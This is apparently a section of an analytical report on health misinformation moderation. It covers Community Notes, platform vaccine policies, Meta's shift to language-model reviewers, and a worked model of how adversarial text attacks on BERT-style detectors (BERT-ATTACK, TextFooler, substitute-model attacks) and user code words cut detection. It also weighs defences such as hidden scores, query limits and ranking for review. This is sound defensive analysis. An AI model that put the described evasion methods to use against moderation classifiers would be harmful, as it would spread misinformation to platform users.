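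Community Notes are spreading to more countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta began testing them in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026 and hopes to end its fact-checking programme there. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

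X also uses Community Notes. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without a note included a false claim about children's vaccines. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the old US programme. Both can be true if volunteers write notes on different posts from those professionals check. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis also concludes that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals.

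Twitter and YouTube had rules against vaccine misinformation in 2021. Twitter, now X, stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules in November 2022, and YouTube ended its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024.

Advertising rules are stricter. TikTok bars advertisements that make false claims about the causes, prevention or treatment of serious conditions, or about the safety of approved vaccines. Meta's *Vaccine Discouragement* policy goes further and bans any advertisement that advises against vaccination. Such a ban is easier for a classifier to apply than a rule against false claims, because it depends on the text's stance rather than the truth of its statements.

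Written rules also don't show how strictly a platform enforces them. In 2022, Meta banned Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine organisation once led by US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that the organisation is back on Facebook and Instagram. Improving a detector would not affect this kind of decision.

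### What the published error rates leave out

According to a Financial Times report cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and Meta aimed to reach at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

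These figures are relative, and Meta didn't give the human error rate. If human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, the models get 8.7% wrong, and if reviewers get 2% wrong, the models get 1.74% wrong. The figures combine all kinds of violation, so the models could be better at recognising nudity and worse at health claims. They also don't separate harmless posts the models remove from harmful posts they leave up, the distinction that matters most for choosing a threshold.

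The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An error rate based on successful appeals would leave out wrongly removed posts whose authors didn't appeal, and misinformation the platform never flagged.

Wrongful restrictions do happen, though the reported cases do not show how often. Pinsof and York (2026), in *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, report that Meta sometimes removes posts or restricts accounts simply for discussing prescription medicines, abortion care or the user's own medical history. Wallace describes several political cases from autumn 2026 that Meta attributed to errors in its systems, including the suspension of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action.

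### An illustrative million posts

The rates in this example are invented because platforms don't publish the real ones. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts about health, of which 1%, or 10,000, are misinformation. Its detector catches 90% of the misinformation (its recall), or 9,000 posts, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000 posts (its false-positive rate), or 19,800. Fewer than a third of its flags are correct, even though nobody has tried to evade it.

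Now suppose that people alter a fifth of the misinformation, or 2,000 posts. The detector would have caught 1,800 of these in their original wording. If 74% of the 1,800 escape, which is the rate at which BERT-ATTACK changed BERT's verdicts on COVID-19 tweets, the detector loses 1,332 catches and is left with 7,668. In general,

posts caught = M × r × (1 − a × e)

where M is the number of misinformation posts, r is the recall, a is the share of them that people alter and e is the share of otherwise-caught posts that escape. Here that is 10,000 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.74) = 7,668.

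Recall has fallen from 90% to about 77%, and the number of missed posts has risen from 1,000 to 2,332. This drop is serious, but much smaller than one would expect from the 74%, because most people in the example don't alter their posts. The result also depends heavily on a: if everybody altered their posts, the detector would catch only 2,340.

The 74% figure is probably too high for a real platform, because BERT-ATTACK had access to the detector's scores, made about 162 queries per text and probably didn't always preserve the false claim. However, other programs changed more than 90% of the verdicts on the same tweets.

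### The price of a lower threshold

The operator could try to catch the posts the detector now misses by lowering the score at which it flags a post. Each percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate means 9,900 more wrongly flagged posts, or 165 more hours of review at one minute per post.

How far the threshold has to fall depends on how the scores are distributed. One simple assumption is that the detector's raw totals (the z of the toy detector) follow a bell curve for harmless posts, another for ordinary misinformation and a third for altered misinformation, all equally wide. The rates above then fix the distances between the curves, and the calculation gives these approximate results:

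| Situation | Misinformation caught | Misinformation missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody alters posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 480 |
| A fifth altered, same threshold | 7,668 | 2,332 | 19,800 | 28% | 458 |
| A fifth altered, threshold lowered to 5% false positives | 8,390 | 1,610 | 49,500 | 14% | 965 |
| A fifth altered, threshold lowered until 9,000 are caught | 9,000 | 1,000 | 119,000 | 7% | 2,130 |

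To get back to 9,000 catches, the platform would have to flag 12% of all harmless posts. Reviewing the flags would take one person working 40 hours a week about 53 weeks, compared with 12 before anyone altered their posts. Moving to the table's second-to-last row adds about 40 wrong flags for each additional catch, and moving from there to the last row adds about 110.

The bell curves may at first overstate how many extra false alarms a lower threshold would cause. Adversarial examples tend to score just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would catch many of them with few extra false alarms. But an attacker who noticed the change could run the search again against the new threshold, leaving the operator with the extra false alarms and without the extra detections.

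### Hidden scores and limits on submissions

Changes elsewhere in the pipeline can make evasion harder without flagging more harmless posts. The simplest change is to hide the detector's scores, which platforms already do. In Hoang and colleagues' tests on undefended detectors, an attack that used only the detector's verdicts succeeded less than half as often as TextFooler, which uses scores, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

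Platforms can accidentally reveal a detector's verdict. The Instagram user who wrote "vachscenes" checked for the information sticker to tell whether the platform had recognised the subject. A label that appears within seconds gives an attacker quick feedback, while silently sending the post to a reviewer's queue gives almost none.

But if platforms keep their reasons for removing a post secret, users can't correct an honest mistake or argue against a wrong decision. Moran and colleagues also say the folk theories result from platforms' secrecy about their algorithms. A reasonable compromise is for platforms to explain the rule a post broke when they remove it, but never publish a score or let users test drafts.

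Limits on repeated submissions also help, and Przybyła and colleagues' fact-checking results give some idea of how much. BERT-ATTACK changed 77% of BERT's verdicts with unlimited queries but only 31% when limited to 50 queries per text. With an escape rate of 31%, the detector in the example would catch 8,442 posts instead of 7,668, so the limit would prevent more than half of the loss.

A limit on repeated attempts works only if the platform counts near-copies of a text across accounts. With a limit of 50 per account, four cooperating accounts could still make 162 attempts between them. Limits can also affect legitimate users. Meta first attributed its suspension of the No Kings account to an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting, which would be expected during a national protest.

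### Practice on a substitute model

Limiting submissions does not stop an attacker who can test texts on another model. Batool, Canino and colleagues, in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems* (2024), note that repeated posting could look like spam and get an account banned. They therefore trained a simple substitute model on statements from LIAR and altered texts until the substitute misclassified them, before submitting each text once to the target, a small neural network.

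The attack used only one query to the target per text, down from between 14 and 114 depending on the attack program, but it also did less damage. TextFooler's edits fooled the substitute on 48% to 62% of the statements, depending on the type of substitute, but lowered the target's accuracy on the whole test set by only 9 or 10 percentage points. The team left the other statements unaltered, so accuracy on the altered ones must have fallen by roughly 16 to 19 points, and most edits that fooled the substitute evidently did not fool the target.

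The target detector was also weak, with 57% accuracy on unaltered statements. That is not far above guessing, so many of its verdicts were probably close to the decision boundary and easy to change. The experiment shows that attackers can practice on a substitute, but not how well this would work against a good detector on a platform.

Poor transfer of attacks between detectors protects the platform more than any query limit could here. A platform can make transfer less likely by training on its own moderation records as well as public datasets. Regular retraining should also help, since edits that fooled last month's detector may fail on this month's. Neither measure would do much against a rewrite in a neutral tone, because many detectors rely on tone.

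### Claims, accounts and reviewers

Claim matching can catch posts that the detector has wrongly accepted. If it recognised half of the 1,332 escaped posts in the example, the total caught would rise from 7,668 to 8,334, and reviewers could consult the fact-check matched to each recovered post. Matching has weaknesses too, especially with typos and changed names, but an edit that fools the detector won't necessarily prevent a match.

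Its usefulness depends on a steady supply of fact-checks. Meta no longer pays for them in the United States and plans to stop in much of Latin America. Community Notes could fill some of the gap, but the Instagram figures suggest that volunteers often don't address the claims that fact-checkers do.

Signals from accounts and groups are harder to disguise than a single post. The word "carrot" is innocent, but a group of 250,000 people whose rules forbid the word "vaccine" is not hard to interpret. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher who was in the carrot group, told the BBC that the emoji confused him at first and then "it clicked". A reviewer who saw only one post would be confused too, but seeing the group's name, rules and recent posts would clear up most of the confusion.

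Code words are a poor signal of misinformation because sex educators also misspell words to keep accurate posts online. A platform that treated every disguised word as evidence of misinformation would punish people trying to keep it from wrongly removing their posts. Action against whole groups also has limits. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found that one anti-vaccine group had a backup group with more than 11,000 members, where a moderator reminded people to use code words. The administrator of another group said Facebook had restored it after an appeal.

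Human reviewers don't share the detector's weaknesses. For example, a look-alike letter that reverses BERT's verdict doesn't change a person's. A language model replacing them may not be as independent of the detector, particularly if the two are similar or share a bias toward sober wording. As Meta uses language models for more of its reviews, it could lose some of this protection even if the models make fewer errors on ordinary posts. The 13% figure isn't enough to determine whether this is happening, because Meta hasn't said whether it covers posts that people altered to evade the system.

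### Automatic removal or ranking for review

The best argument for automatic removal is speed. Axelrod and colleagues found that people shared most videos within a short period, usually soon after publication, and they cite an estimate that YouTube took 41 days on average to remove a video that broke its rules. By then, most people who were going to see the video would have seen it. Automatic removal also needs no reviewers, which matters because a large platform may receive far more flagged posts than people can read.

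The Oversight Board reports that when it considered whether Meta should handle COVID-19 misinformation differently by region, Meta argued that this would make the rules less clear and fair and significantly increase enforcement errors. Simple rules that apply everywhere are easier to automate, but they ignore local differences in the risk a claim poses.

In the example with altered posts, however, automatic removal would delete 19,800 harmless posts, some of which would be accurate health information, along with 7,668 pieces of misinformation. For 90% of removals to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.09%. Even Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's repaired detector, which wrongly flagged only 0.2% of old YouTube comments, would not meet that threshold.

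Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 5% of the wrong ones. The platform would then remove about 6,900 pieces of misinformation and 990 harmless posts, and the review would take 458 hours. Compared with removing every flagged post, review would leave up about 770 more pieces of misinformation but spare about 18,800 harmless posts.

Evasion also becomes harder if the detector only ranks posts for review. The propaganda sentence that got past the BiLSTM still scored 0.453. That is far above the score of a typical harmless post, so a reviewer working through the ranked queue may well reach it. The attacker has to push the score much lower, without knowing how low is enough.

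The platform can also take account of how many people are likely to see a post. One way is to rank posts by

priority = score × expected views

If priority is the detector's score multiplied by expected views, a post with a score of 0.45 and 100,000 expected views has a priority of 45,000, while one with a score of 0.95 and 1,000 expected views has a priority of 950. Lowering the first post's score from 0.95 to 0.45 roughly halves its priority but leaves it well ahead of the second. This ranking directs reviewers to posts where misinformation could do most harm, and a post gets more scrutiny as it spreads. The scores still matter, because detectors can be confidently wrong about altered text, and a post that scores 0.001 would need an enormous audience to reach the top of the queue.

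Ranking doesn't help with posts that nobody has time to review, and a post may spread while it waits. The platform could temporarily limit the reach of high-priority posts until someone reviews them. If the detector is wrong, this does less harm than deletion, provided the review is quick. According to Wallace, during a dispute in Brazil's 2026 presidential election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That promise covered a handful of accounts, whereas the example produces more than 27,000 flags per million posts.

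For most health claims, the case for ranking is stronger than the case for automatic removal, because a detector that is wrong about most of the posts it flags shouldn't delete them by itself. Automatic removal is easier to defend for near-identical copies of a post that a person has already judged to break the rules, because the detector only has to recognise the copy, not decide whether the claim is false. The match must still be strict enough to distinguish "polio" from "flu", and anyone whose post is removed needs a way to appeal to a person.
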